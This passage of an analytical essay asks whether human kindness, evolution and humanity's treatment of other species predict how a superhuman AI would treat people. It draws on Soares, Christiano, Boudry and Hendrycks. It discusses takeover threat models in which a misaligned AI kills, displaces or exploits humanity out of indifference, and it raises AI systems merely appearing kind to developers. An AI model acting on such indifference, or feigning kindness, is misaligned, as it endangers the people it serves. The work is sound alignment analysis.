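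PavleMiha's worry that the surviving humans are a biased sample could apply to whole species too. If every omnicidal species destroys itself before it can wonder about AI, then everyone who wonders about AI will belong to a non-omnicidal species. They will observe that their own species is non-omnicidal whether *q* is 90% or 1%, so they can't use that observation to choose between those values.

This would be a serious objection if omnicidal species always destroyed themselves in time. Let *s* be the chance that one survives long enough to ask the question, and suppose non-omnicidal species always do. Among the species that ask, the share that are non-omnicidal is then

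*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*s*)

If *s* is zero, the share equals 1 for any *q* above zero, and the objection succeeds completely. If *s* is 1, the share is *q*, because there is no selection. The last column below gives the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times more likely the human observation is if *q* is 90% than if it is 1%.

| Chance that an omnicidal species survives to ask | Non-omnicidal share if *q* is 1% | Non-omnicidal share if *q* is 90% | Strength of the evidence |
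|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 90% | 90 to 1 |
| 50% | 2% | 95% | 48 to 1 |
| 10% | 9% | 99% | 11 to 1 |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |

Even if nine out of ten omnicidal species had already destroyed themselves, the human case would still favour the higher value of *q* by 11 to 1. The true proportion is probably much lower, because for nearly all of human history nobody could have killed everyone. A Bronze Age king who wanted to end humanity had only spears and a few thousand men, so his species would have survived, and its philosophers could have noticed that people like him were common.

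Survival alone is little evidence of human goals, so the case rests on what people visibly want and do, such as giving money to strangers. The fact that only species that avoid extinction remain to be observed doesn't explain such behavior, because an ungenerous species armed only with spears would have survived just as well.

A better version of the objection is about cooperation rather than extinction. If most members of a species wanted all the others dead, they would hardly raise children together, let alone build computers. Anyone able to ask about AI must therefore come from a species whose members can tolerate one another. This makes *s* close to zero for species that are omnicidal in the strict sense, so the rarity of omnicidal people is very weak evidence about *q*. The objection weakens the evidence about lethal indifference less, because indifferent agents can cooperate for as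 long as they need each other, and a species of them might well build an AI.

Selection by extinction is more of a problem for the years since 1945. A large nuclear war would have left far fewer people alive, and the survivors would have had less time to write about AI. The absence of such a war is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of leaders' restraint than it looks.

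## The reply that human sociality was selected for

For most of prehistory, people lived in small groups, and a person nobody would feed or defend was likely to die young and leave few children. Many critics of the argument from the human case think this is why people mostly spare one another. On their account, natural selection favoured sociality, so human mildness is not evidence of what imperfect optimization yields in general. An AI system has no such history, and if its training went wrong, there might be nothing to make it mild.

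A LessWrong commenter argued that human niceness comes from helping relatives, trading favours and perhaps competition between groups, and that none of these would make a powerful AI nice. Such an AI shares no genes with people. If it still worried that people might switch it off for being unpleasant, it would not be the kind of AI that people fear most.

The reply is an objection to the third premise, that humans are informative about other processes. Its strength depends on how much of human kindness these mechanisms explain, and each mechanism works only under certain conditions.

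### Helping relatives

A gene that makes its carrier help relatives can spread even if the help costs the carrier some offspring, because relatives often carry the same gene. Hamilton (1964) worked out the condition in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour*. In the notation of the textbook chapter *Kin Selection*, help evolves if

*rB* > *C*

where *C* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *B* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is their relatedness. A first cousin has an *r* of 1/8, so help that costs one offspring must bring the cousin more than eight. Hamilton illustrated the rule with imaginary organisms whose genes fully determine their behaviour. None of them would die to save any one other individual, but all of them would die to save more than two brothers, four half-brothers or eight first cousins.

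The same reasoning covers harm. In Hamilton's model, an organism gains by robbing its sibling if it can use at least half of what it takes. With a half-sibling, a quarter is enough. Hamilton concluded that, from a gene's point of view, it is worth depriving a large number of distant relatives for a small advantage. If *r* is close to zero, even severe damage to the victim barely counts against the gain. A creature shaped only by kin selection would be devoted to its family but would kill non-relatives for a small gain.

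People also care for non-relatives, and one reason may be that there is no direct way for them to detect shared genes. They respond instead to cues, such as growing up nearby or having a baby's round face and large eyes, and these cues also pick out neighbours' children and kittens. Hamilton expected helpful traits to be most common in species whose members stay close to their birthplace, since their neighbours tend to be relatives. Human foragers move around too much for this to fully explain why people care for non-relatives.

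Kin selection doesn't require the helper and the helped to be equally strong. Parents look after a newborn even though it can't repay or punish anyone.

### Trading favours

Unrelated individuals can gain by helping each other if they meet often enough. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

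Repeating the game changes this, as Axelrod and Hamilton showed in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981). A player using a strategy called tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. Let *w* be the chance that there will be another round. Against an opponent who plays tit-for-tat, the average total scores are

tit-for-tat: 3/(1 − *w*)

always defecting: 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)

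alternating between defecting and cooperating: 5/(1 − *w*²)

In a population where everyone plays tit-for-tat, a rare newcomer does no better by always defecting if *w* is 1/2 or more, and no better by alternating if *w* is 2/3 or more. So no rare newcomer can do better if *w* is at least 2/3, meaning that the average game lasts at least three rounds.

This result assumes that each player can hurt the other by defecting. If *w* is 0.9, a player facing tit-for-tat earns 30 points by always cooperating and 14 by always defecting. But if the other player cannot stop cooperating, like a peasant whose grain a lord can seize every year, always defecting earns 50. Reciprocity then gives the lord no reason to hold back, and a longer future makes things worse for the peasant.

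### Reputation and the punishment of bullies

Most people also deal with many partners who talk to each other. Suppose refusing to help someone would lose you later help worth *B* if the relevant people heard about it, and the chance that they hear is *q*. Helping then leaves you better off when *qB* is greater than *C*, what you give up by helping. If *B* is 4 and *C* is 1, this holds when they hear about more than a quarter of refusals.

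Reputation explains why someone would behave well when others might find out, but it doesn't immediately explain why anyone would care about others. Partner choice may explain this, because a friend who helps only when it benefits them will leave when you fall ill, which is when you most need a friend. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares presents this argument for the people he disagrees with. They point out that sociopathy has not spread through the whole population, and that people are fairly good at spotting those who want to make deals with them but don't really care about them, who do less well. Real concern that others can easily verify may therefore be more useful than clever calculation.

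The anthropologist Christopher Boehm emphasized punishment. In his account, hunter-gatherers stay fairly equal because the rest of the group unites against anyone who tries to dominate it, first with mockery, then with shunning, exile and, in extreme cases, killing. Weapons make this easier because a weak man with a spear can kill a much stronger one, especially while he sleeps.

The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks these killings gradually changed human nature. If groups kept executing their most violent men, genes for a hot temper would have become rarer, and humans would in effect have domesticated themselves. Russian researchers produced a similar change in foxes on a fur farm. They bred only the tamest and got strikingly friendly animals within a few decades. The change in humans is harder to establish because nobody can count prehistoric executions or tell how many of the victims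 had already had children.

Wrangham distinguishes between lashing out in anger and planned violence. Executing a bully requires planning, so this kind of selection would have reduced lashing out without reducing planned violence, and may even have favoured the latter. That would help explain how a species can sit peacefully among strangers on a crowded bus and also organize massacres. This is a mixed result for the argument from the human case, since a powerful AI system would be dangerous mainly through planned actions.

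The mechanisms differ in how far they protect someone who can't fight back.

| Mechanism | What it requires | Protection for the powerless |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Shared genes | Yes, for relatives |
| Reciprocity | Repeated dealings and the ability to withhold help | None |
| Reputation and partner choice | Observers who can take their help elsewhere | Only if observers mind how others treat the weak |
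| Punishment of bullies | A coalition stronger than any one member | Only if the coalition takes their side |

All of these mechanisms except kin selection depend on rough equality of power, though not necessarily between the aggressor and the victim. A bully much stronger than his victim can still be deterred if the victim's friends together are stronger than he is. No human coalition could deter an AI system stronger than all of humanity.

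However, a trait can outlast the conditions that favoured it. People evolved among rough equals, but someone who came to care about others in that setting may keep caring after gaining power over them. Selection could also have produced kindness that fades when a person no longer needs anyone, which would have let a successful chief keep more food. The rulers discussed earlier suggest that some human kindness does fade in this way, though they are a biased sample.

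### Altruism and war

If selection favoured getting along within a group, it may also have favoured attacking other groups. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) models how the two could have evolved together. Each simulated person is either altruistic or selfish, and either tolerant of other groups or hostile to them (parochial). Only parochial altruists fight, since a selfish person won't risk death for the group.

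Altruism and parochialism both put a person at a disadvantage within the group. An altruist gives up 1 unit to create 2 units that all 26 members of a generation share, so the altruist gets back less than a tenth of a unit. Parochial people miss out on peaceful trade with tolerant outsiders. Each trait should therefore disappear without the other.

War can reverse this. When two groups meet and relations turn hostile, the chance of war equals the difference between their shares of fighters. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other are fighters, the chance of war is 20%. The group with more fighters then has a 60% chance of winning, and otherwise the war ends in a draw. About 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger group wins, it also kills half of the losing group's remaining members, and its offspring settle on their land. Groups with many parochial altruists therefore replace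 groups with few, even though each fighter would on average have had more children by staying at home.

*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* describes a simulation of 20 groups in which everyone starts out tolerant and selfish. Over thousands of generations, the population is usually either peaceful or warlike. When it is peaceful, 4% of people are parochial altruists and about a quarter of meetings between groups are hostile. When it is warlike, two-thirds are parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. The population can switch from peace to war in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

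In the warlike condition, about 3.6% of the population dies in war each generation. That isn't an implausible amount of killing, since Choi and Bowles cite an estimate for early humans more than three times as high. Larger groups and more migration make parochial altruists rarer, because both make the groups more alike.

In the model, evenly matched groups rarely fight, however hostile they are, and the losing side's death toll rises with the imbalance of power. Groups hold back mostly because the other side is strong. If human kindness came from a process like this, it was limited to people's own groups, and selection had no tendency to extend it to everyone.

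Choi and Bowles showed that genes for parochialism and for altruism of this kind could have spread together if they existed, but acknowledged that they had no evidence of such genes. They also pointed out that teaching can easily redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders.

*Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) reports that scholars heavily criticized the assumptions used to fit the model to human prehistory, and that most now find its genetic interpretation implausible. The model may still describe how people's preferences shift over a lifetime or a few generations. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* mentions rival explanations of human cooperation that don't require an enemy: the need to raise children together and the need to find food together.

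Böhm and colleagues tested the cultural interpretation in five studies with 1,121 participants. Earlier researchers had inferred hostility to outsiders from how much people gave up for different recipients, which makes a completely selfish person look even-handed. Böhm and colleagues instead had participants divide money between a member of their own group and an outsider, with none of it for themselves. They used a separate set of choices to measure how much participants would give up for a member of their own group.

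About half of the 2,156 measurements showed people weighing insiders and outsiders equally, and another 43% showed a mild preference for insiders. All other patterns, including a willingness to sacrifice insiders' money to hurt outsiders, made up about 6%. In most of the samples, people who were more generous to their own group were also fairer to outsiders, so altruism doesn't have to involve hostility toward outsiders.

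The participants included German football fans and supporters of the two main American parties, and rivalry between such groups is rarely lethal. The Nyangatom of Ethiopia, by contrast, regularly fight their neighbours. Of 111 Nyangatom participants, 100 mildly favoured their own people over members of a hostile group. Those who lived near the border, and had taken part in more fighting, were more generous to other Nyangatom than those who lived further away, but no more biased against the enemy. In an American sample, individuals were slightly more biased against groups with which they saw more conflict than against other groups. That doesn't fit the original model, in which a person is either parochial or tolerant.

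These results are more encouraging than the simulation, but they don't measure kindness in Christiano's sense. The participants gave up nothing by being fair to an outsider, so we can't infer how much they would have given up to keep that outsider alive.

### Soares's case that niceness is contingent

In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares mainly argues against the hope that, even if selection explains human niceness, any mind that has to deal with others will develop something similar. Besides the doubts about reflection discussed earlier, he gives three reasons to think that human niceness depended on human circumstances.

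He first points out that other traits could have served the same purpose as kindness. Kindness helped our ancestors have more children, presumably because it made them easier to trust and so better at forming alliances. But many people trust a bank with their savings without thinking that it cares about them, and an agent can also earn trust through a long record of honesty, by having a mind that others can read, or by merging completely with a potential ally. These options were hard for early humans, who could not inspect each other's brains, but they might be easier for AI systems, which could perhaps show one another their code.

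This seems right, but it shows only that a need for cooperation doesn't guarantee kindness, not how often a learning process would find an alternative to kindness first. Humans also had some access to honest record-keeping, and they became kind anyway.

Soares also argues that many details of human niceness are contingent. Kindness was a means to having more children, and he would be surprised if there were only one way for a mind to adopt it as an end. Besides the settings mentioned earlier, such as how long patience lasts, a mind has to draw a line between tolerating someone and befriending them. A small difference could be disastrous. Power corrupts humans in ways people have learned to watch for, but a slightly different kind of power might corrupt an alien mind in a slightly different way, and nobody would know what to guard against.

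A commenter who had reviewed much of the work Soares was criticizing suggested, much like Turner and Pope, that engineers could copy the relevant features of human brains and ignore the calorie shortages and slow neurons that led to them. The commenter also did not want to reproduce everyday niceness in all its detail, and thought the hard part would be getting a system to care about others for their own sake at all. Both proposals help only if developers set out to make a system kind.

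Soares's third reason concerns empathy. People may understand each other by using the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves. This shortcut would work well because human brains are much alike, and it would also make it easy to feel pain at the thought of someone else's. For example, when you see a stranger shut his hand in a car door, you wince before considering whether you like him.

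An AI system may have several separate parts that serve the functions pain serves in humans, rather than a single counterpart to pain. It could then predict human suffering very accurately without any of those parts responding. Soares offers this as one example of how a different kind of mind could respond differently to the same training, not as proof that AI systems will lack empathy. He compares people who have met only human minds to people who know only biology and might expect every powerful vehicle to be edible because horses are.

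The same commenter suspected that AI systems would also use the shortcut, since machine learning tends to find easy solutions and AI research seemed to be heading that way. But the shortcut is easy for humans because they resemble the people they are modeling. An AI system might find it easiest to model another copy of itself this way.

People's concern for animals suggests that caring about others doesn't strictly require empathy of this kind. Crowds spend hours pouring water over stranded whales, whose inner lives they can barely imagine. But few people do as much for wasps, and concern seems to fade as creatures become less like us.

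### What the selection story leaves out

The selection story has trouble explaining the behaviour that matters most to the argument. Someone who buys malaria nets for strangers on another continent doesn't help their own genes, gets no favours in return and, if the gift is anonymous, gains no reputation. Christiano made this point in his exchange with Soares. People can easily tell the powerful from the weak, and relatives from strangers, yet they care a little about all of them, so mistaking strangers for cousins isn't a sufficient explanation.

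A critic can answer that drives don't have to change when beliefs do. For example, a woman who knows that a kitten isn't a baby may still want to pick it up.

This is probably correct, but it also gives the optimist some support. If concern for powerless strangers is a by-product of drives that evolved for relatives and allies, then it arose because selection shaped those drives imprecisely, not because selection favoured it for its own sake. The argument from the human case needs a by-product of this kind. The critic can still insist that this concern would not have arisen without a core of sociality that was selected for.

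AI training might supply another core. Christiano pointed out that AI systems are also under selection, since developers keep the versions that do what people like and train them to imitate people who are often kind. He thought that, before seeing the results, one would have about as much reason to expect kindness from this process as from human evolution, and that humans had had stronger incentives to be unkind. Early humans could gain by merely appearing kind, just as an AI system could satisfy its developers that way.

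Christiano's other answer was that selection hardly increases or decreases tiny amounts of kindness. Population genetics supports him if one takes the amounts literally. As a rule of thumb, selection can't reliably remove a gene variant that lowers fitness by less than about 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the effective size of the breeding population. A common estimate of *N* for ancestral humans is 10,000, which gives a threshold of one part in 20,000. A variant that made people give up a billionth of their fitness for strangers would have an effect 50,000 times smaller than that threshold.

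By the same calculation, selection could not have spread such a variant for its benefits either. If tiny amounts of kindness exist, they must come from how minds happen to be built and how they learn, so the history of human sociality gives both sides less evidence about them than they would like.

This answer is weak because such slight kindness may not exist on its own. Someone who would spend a billionth of the universe on weaker creatures probably has a general warmth that also leads him to share his lunch, which would have left him noticeably worse off when food was scarce. In that case, selection acted on the disposition as a whole, and the critics' explanation applies.

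### Whether AI is safer because it did not evolve

Some writers draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. The philosopher Maarten Boudry regards natural selection as a brutal competition that produces selfish and aggressive creatures by default, with altruism evolving only under special conditions. A male lion that takes over a pride, for example, often kills the cubs, because their mothers will then be ready to mate sooner. On this view, humans are mild in spite of evolution, and a machine that didn't evolve this way should be easier to live with. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argues that AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

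Boudry was responding to Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who thinks AI systems are already undergoing natural selection because they meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it: they vary, new versions inherit features from old ones, and some succeed in the market while others are discarded. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour deceptive, power-seeking systems with weak moral constraints.

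Boudry accepts that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but points out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders choose which dogs mate, and they usually don't breed dogs that attack people. He argues that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness, and that AI is much closer to a domestic animal because people decide which systems to build and release. Competition need not change this if customers want safety. Airlines, for example, compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer.

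He admits that domestication has limits. Dogs still bite, and cattle still struggle at the slaughterhouse after thousands of years of breeding. He also agrees with Hendrycks that it would be very dangerous to let superintelligent systems fight for survival in a truly Darwinian environment. Simon Friederich, his co-author on the academic paper behind the essay, became less worried about evolved selfishness but still worried about other routes to disaster.

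Boudry's argument is a fairly good reason to expect less spite and less love of domination from AI systems than from evolved predators. It is a much weaker reason to expect that they won't kill people out of indifference. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips isn't selfish in the ordinary sense, since it might let someone destroy it if that led to more paperclips, but its lack of an evolutionary past wouldn't make it care about people.

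The comparison with dogs also omits that dogs descend from wolves, which already lived in packs, fed each other's young and read each other's moods. The first breeders therefore started with a social animal. Boudry himself quotes Darwin's remark that breeders can act only on visible traits, while nature acts on the whole machinery of life. Developers who select for friendly behaviour may be limited in the same way if they can't see the goals that produce it.

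### How much of the human case survives

People refrain from killing their equals partly because natural selection favoured such restraint, and the critics are right that we shouldn't expect it from an arbitrary system with badly shaped goals. But they haven't shown that kindness towards the powerless, on which human survival might depend, requires the same evolutionary history.

To see what difference this makes, suppose there is a 50% chance that such kindness requires something like the social selection that humans went through. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that AI training supplies a substitute. Leaving aside every other difference between brains and neural networks, the human case is then relevant to AI with a probability of

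0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 60%

Someone who began with the loosely held 1% from the earlier table would end up at about 30%. If they were certain that social selection is required, the probability of relevance would fall to 20%, and they would end up at the 11% calculated earlier. To stay near 1%, they would have to be almost certain both that kindness needs a social history and that no form of AI training can substitute for one.

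## The reply that humans displaced other species

People mostly don't kill one another, but they live among others roughly as powerful as they are. A superhuman AI system would be much more powerful than people, just as people are much more powerful than other animals. Humans have driven many animal species extinct, usually without meaning to. Critics can therefore accept that few people are omnicidal and still expect a more powerful AI to be deadly.

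The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls a version of this worry the gorilla problem. Millions of years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are stronger than people, but people are more intelligent, so the survival of gorillas now depends on what people do. Russell asks whether humans could keep control of their future after building machines more intelligent than themselves.

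His question is about control rather than extinction. Both species of gorilla are critically endangered, mainly because of hunting, disease and the loss of forest, and gorillas have no say in the human decisions that affect them. Yet the gorillas of the Virunga mountains in central Africa increased from about 250 in 1981 to about 600 in 2016, because people guarded them and treated the sick. Gorillas may survive even though they have lost control of their future.

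### Early hunters and the largest animals

Most of the largest land animals died out within the last 50,000 years. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating mammals that weighed at least a tonne, of which only 11 survived. In Australia, most of the extinctions happened between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. Extinctions in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago, and New Zealand lost its giant birds about 600 years ago.

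Svenning and colleagues conclude that humans were the main cause of the extinctions. Mammoths and other large animals had survived many earlier ice ages, some of them colder than the last. The losses were mostly among large animals, which breed slowly and so recover slowly from hunting, while small animals and plants mostly survived. Losses were worst in places such as Australia and the Americas, where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive, and milder in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside human hunters.

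Genomes provide separate evidence. An animal has two copies of most of its DNA, and in a small population the two copies tend to share a recent ancestor, so researchers can estimate the size of past breeding populations from how much the copies differ along the genome. Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues did this for 139 living species of large mammals in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (2023) and found clear declines in 91% of them.

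To test whether climate was responsible, they fitted a model of temperature and rainfall to population sizes from 742,000 to 100,000 years ago, then used it to predict the last 100,000 years. The predictions were good at first but became steadily worse towards the present. The best of 32 models used only the dates when humans arrived or became established in each region. Some other late change could explain the same pattern, but humans arrived in different regions tens of thousands of years apart, which makes a single alternative cause unlikely.

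Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt reached the opposite conclusion for North America in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (2021). They used the number of dated remains from each period as a stand-in for the size of animal and human populations. Radiocarbon dates are uncertain, so they generated many possible sequences of dates and fitted a model to each. Animal numbers fell when the climate cooled, but had no detectable relationship with human numbers between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago.

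Other researchers objected that no accurate proxy for population size exists for that period, and Stewart and colleagues (2022) defended their findings in a reply. Svenning and colleagues also cite studies of spores from dung fungi, which indicate how many large herbivores lived nearby. In eastern North America, the spores declined before the sharp cooling that some researchers blame for the animals' decline.

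Stewart and colleagues' test is also better at detecting a rapid slaughter than slow overhunting. Suppose hunting made a species decline by 0.1% a year. The herds would shrink by only 4% during a hunter's 40 adult years, which he could hardly notice, but a population of a million would fall to a single pair after about 13,000 years. Archaeological sites in South America where people killed now-extinct animals span about 10,000 years, so such a slow decline is possible.

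Direct evidence of hunting is uneven. Researchers have found no kill sites for extinct large animals in Australia, and according to *Australia's First Peoples*, someone probably cut one famous kangaroo bone after it had dried out or fossilized. A study of South American fossils, *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models*, still treats the cause of the extinctions there as unsettled.

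Cardini (2025), in *Destructive by nature?*, notes that most of the animals that died out had survived earlier climate changes, so humans would have played a decisive role even if they only tipped the balance against animals already struggling with a changing climate. That seems the most likely explanation for many of the losses. The hunters may still have given the animals some weight. A band that refused to kill mammoths would have given up tonnes of meat and might have gone hungry. In the notation used for kindness, *c* was large, so the extinctions are weak evidence about whether *k* was zero.

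### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals are a closer comparison to people than mammoths are. They made tools and could have children with *Homo sapiens*, but they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, several thousand years after *Homo sapiens* spread into Europe.

*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) sorts the proposed causes into four groups: small and isolated populations, a changing environment, competition with *Homo sapiens*, and interbreeding. Several may have contributed. According to *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP*, nobody has substantiated direct fighting between the two species, though *Homo sapiens* may have kept Neanderthals out of the best territory just by living there.

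Climate alone does not explain the Neanderthals' disappearance very well. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* estimates how much territory had a climate that suited them. The area was small when they disappeared, but it had been similarly small around 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, and they survived both times.

Humans and Neanderthals certainly interbred. *Faster inference of complex demographic models from large allele frequency spectra* notes that people of non-African descent get about 1–4% of their DNA from Neanderthals. In Amadei and colleagues' model, small groups of *Homo sapiens* repeatedly join Neanderthal communities, and neither species has any advantage over the other. Neanderthal genes almost vanish within 10,000 to 30,000 years. However, this result depends heavily on the assumption of an effectively unlimited supply of newcomers, so the model shows only that absorption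 was possible.

In *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against absorption in at least one region. They obtained DNA from 27 late Neanderthals in Belgium and France, where *Homo sapiens* had been present from about 47,000 years ago. They found no sign of the recent *Homo sapiens* ancestry that repeated immigration into Neanderthal groups should have left. They also found no build-up of harmful mutations, which counts against a gradual genetic decline.

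If competition was the main cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance, their case is worrying, because *Homo sapiens* could have displaced a very similar species without setting out to kill anyone. But the cause is too uncertain for this to be strong evidence. If Neanderthals were instead absorbed through interbreeding, their case would have little bearing on AI, because humans and AI systems can't interbreed.

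### Livestock, wild mammals and current extinctions

The human role in recent losses is much less doubtful. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), a study led by Lior Greenspoon, estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and domesticated mammals combined. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute, where Greenspoon works, estimates that wild mammals now weigh only about 60 million tonnes, a fall of 70%. The figures for the 1850s rest on limited data, but the change is too large for ordinary errors to explain.

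Butler Nature's *For every kilogram of wild land mammal there are over 50 kilograms* (2024) reports an earlier estimate of 20 million tonnes for wild land mammals, compared with 390 million for people and 630 million for livestock. Pigs alone outweigh all wild land mammals. The estimate for wild land mammals leaves out those in the sea, which make up most wild mammal biomass.

Marine mammals show why the survival of a species is a weak standard. Their total biomass has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, largely because of whaling, but only about 2% of their species died out in that time. If an AI system reduced humanity by the same proportion, the population would fall by about 5.6 billion, but the species would survive.

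Biologists measure extinction rates in extinctions per million species-years, where one species-year is one species existing for one year. Conservationists have recorded about 80 extinctions since 1500 among roughly 6,000 mammal species, which gives

80 / (6,000 × 525 years) ≈ 25 per million species-years

Common estimates of the natural rate range from about 0.1 to 2, so mammals have been dying out roughly 13 to 250 times as fast as they otherwise would. Most of the uncertainty comes from the natural rate. According to *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, the current rate is also higher than during two natural upheavals, about 34 million years ago and at the start of the Pleistocene, about 2.6 million years ago. The losses may well continue, since Svenning and colleagues count about 47% of living mammal species weighing at least 10 kg as threatened with extinction.

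People wanted a few of these animals gone. Tasmania's government paid a bounty for dead thylacines, the striped marsupial predators that died out in the twentieth century. More often, species died out because people cleared land for timber or farming, or because their ships brought rats to islands where birds nested on the ground. A farmer who drains a marsh can wipe out a species of snail without ever learning that it existed.

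### What people spend on other species

People also go to some trouble to keep other species alive. Governments protect about 17% of the world's land, though often only on paper. Svenning and colleagues report that since the early 1960s, Europe's beavers and bison have each increased more than 160-fold and its wolves more than 19-fold. These increases are so large partly because hunters had left very few animals. Still, hunters could easily have wiped out Europe's wolves, and much of the recovery came from people becoming more willing to live near them.

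Conservation spending offers a rough check on Christiano's claim that people devote much more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker agents want. A widely cited estimate for 2019 put it at $124–143 billion, when world output was about $87 trillion. The share is therefore

$124–143 billion / $87 trillion ≈ 0.14–0.16%

This share is about 1,500 times the millionth that Christiano claimed. Not all of the money reflects kindness in his sense, because a protected forest also supplies clean water, attracts tourists and pleases people who like forests. But even if only 1% of it was spent for the animals' own sake, the share would still be 15 times his figure.

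People also pay for harm, which is a more serious problem. By the same estimate, governments gave farming, forestry and fishing $274–542 billion in subsidies that damage wildlife, at least twice what the world spent on conservation. Many taxpayers fund both. The subsidies show that other aims can easily outweigh a small amount of concern for wildlife, though they don't prove that the people who support them don't care about wildlife at all.

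The estimate also put the cost of adequately protecting the world's wildlife at $722–967 billion a year, or roughly 1% of world output. People were willing to spend about 0.15% of world output and, as one would expect, some species recovered while many others declined.

By contrast, if keeping humans alive takes no more than the billionth of resources estimated earlier, an AI system with a *k* of 0.15% towards people would be willing to devote over a million times the amount needed. This is the best answer to the gorilla problem, though it assumes that the AI would care about people at least roughly as much as people care about wildlife, which the record of human conservation can't establish.

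Wealth may also affect whether an agent spares other species. Someone replying to a critic of Christiano argued that billionaires can care about nature reserves because they have enough meat, while starving people will not spare animals. On this view, an AI that owned most of a galaxy would resemble the billionaire. But the critic had already pointed out that an agent able to turn any matter into descendants it cared about could regard all available energy as food. Such an agent would always have a use for more, so it might never have enough to spare any for other species.

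### Factory farming

Chickens are one of the species least at risk of extinction. Our World in Data estimates that poultry make up 71% of the total weight of all birds, though the figure for wild birds is uncertain. Farmers kill roughly 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. Typical meat chickens live for about six weeks in a crowded shed, and breeders have made them grow so fast that many have trouble walking. People would work hard to stop chickens from dying out, but they do little to give them lives that chickens would want.

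Christiano's definition of kindness concerns what weaker agents want, so farming is a harder test of his claim than conservation. Suppose a shopper who earns $50,000 a year eats 250 eggs a year, and eggs from uncaged hens cost eight cents more each. Switching to them would cost her an extra $20 a year, or 0.04% of her income. If she knows how caged hens live and still buys the cheaper eggs, her *k* towards those hens is less than 0.04%.

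Her *k* could still be well above a millionth, which for her would be five cents a year. Factory farming is therefore compatible with Christiano's claim, but it shows that such slight kindness guarantees little, because a shopper who would pay five cents to spare a hen does not help the hen if sparing it costs $20.

An AI system might similarly keep billions of people alive in miserable conditions because they are useful to it. This is probably not the most likely outcome, because a very capable system would soon find something more useful than people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people keep cows partly because they can't yet take a cow apart and make something better from the pieces. If laboratories learn to grow good meat, the number of cows may fall sharply.

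The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1915 but only about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors had replaced them. Soares points out that the remaining horses survive because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that enjoyed having people around would likewise keep some, but he thinks nobody knows how to build one that does. Such fondness may also preserve only a small part of a population, as it did with horses.

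### Three comparisons

The argument from the human case, the gorilla problem and the condom story use the same species to make different predictions.

| Comparison | Prediction for people under a stronger AI | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and other humans | Most people survive, though some groups may suffer atrocities | People have similar innate drives and roughly equal power |
| Humans and other species | People lose most of their territory, and many die; some survive because the AI likes them or finds them useful | People can speak, the AI would know they were there, and sparing them might cost it very little |
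| Humans and evolution | The AI pursues its own goals instead of its designers' | Evolution has no wishes, and nobody can hurt it |

The comparison with evolution doesn't directly show whether humans would survive an AI that ignored its designers' intentions. People who use condoms don't harm evolution, but such an AI could either kill its designers or leave them alone.

How people treat each other is better evidence about minds with human drives, but animals are the better comparison when one side is much more powerful. Animals can't retaliate, so fear explains little of the restraint people show towards them. They are also outside the group that most people care about most, as humans might be for an AI. The treatment of animals is therefore probably the better guide to how much kindness a stronger agent shows to outsiders, but not to what that kindness would lead it to do, because people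 sparing animals and an AI sparing humans would have to give up very different amounts.

Speech is an important difference between people and animals. The researcher Katja Grace has argued that ants could do useful work for people, such as cleaning narrow pipes. She thinks people don't trade with them mainly because they can't talk to them. People could offer an AI their labour and tell it what they wanted. Soares replied that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into better trading partners. He is probably right about labour, but telling an AI what they want would still help people if the AI cared about them at all.

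Speech has not always protected weaker people from stronger ones. Cardini quotes General J. H. Carleton, who fought the Navajo and Apache for the United States and compared the disappearance of Native Americans to that of the mammoths. In the 1860s his campaign forced thousands of Navajo to march to an internment camp, where perhaps a quarter of the prisoners died. In 1868, Navajo leaders negotiated a treaty that let the survivors return to part of their land. The camp had become expensive to run, so releasing them also saved the United States money. Speech seems to help most when the stronger side gives up little by agreeing to what the weaker side asks for.

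An AI would also be much less likely to destroy people by accident. A farmer who drains a marsh may not know about the snail living there, but an AI could hardly overlook eight billion people. This removes one common cause of extinction, though an AI that knew about people and didn't care about them could still kill them all.

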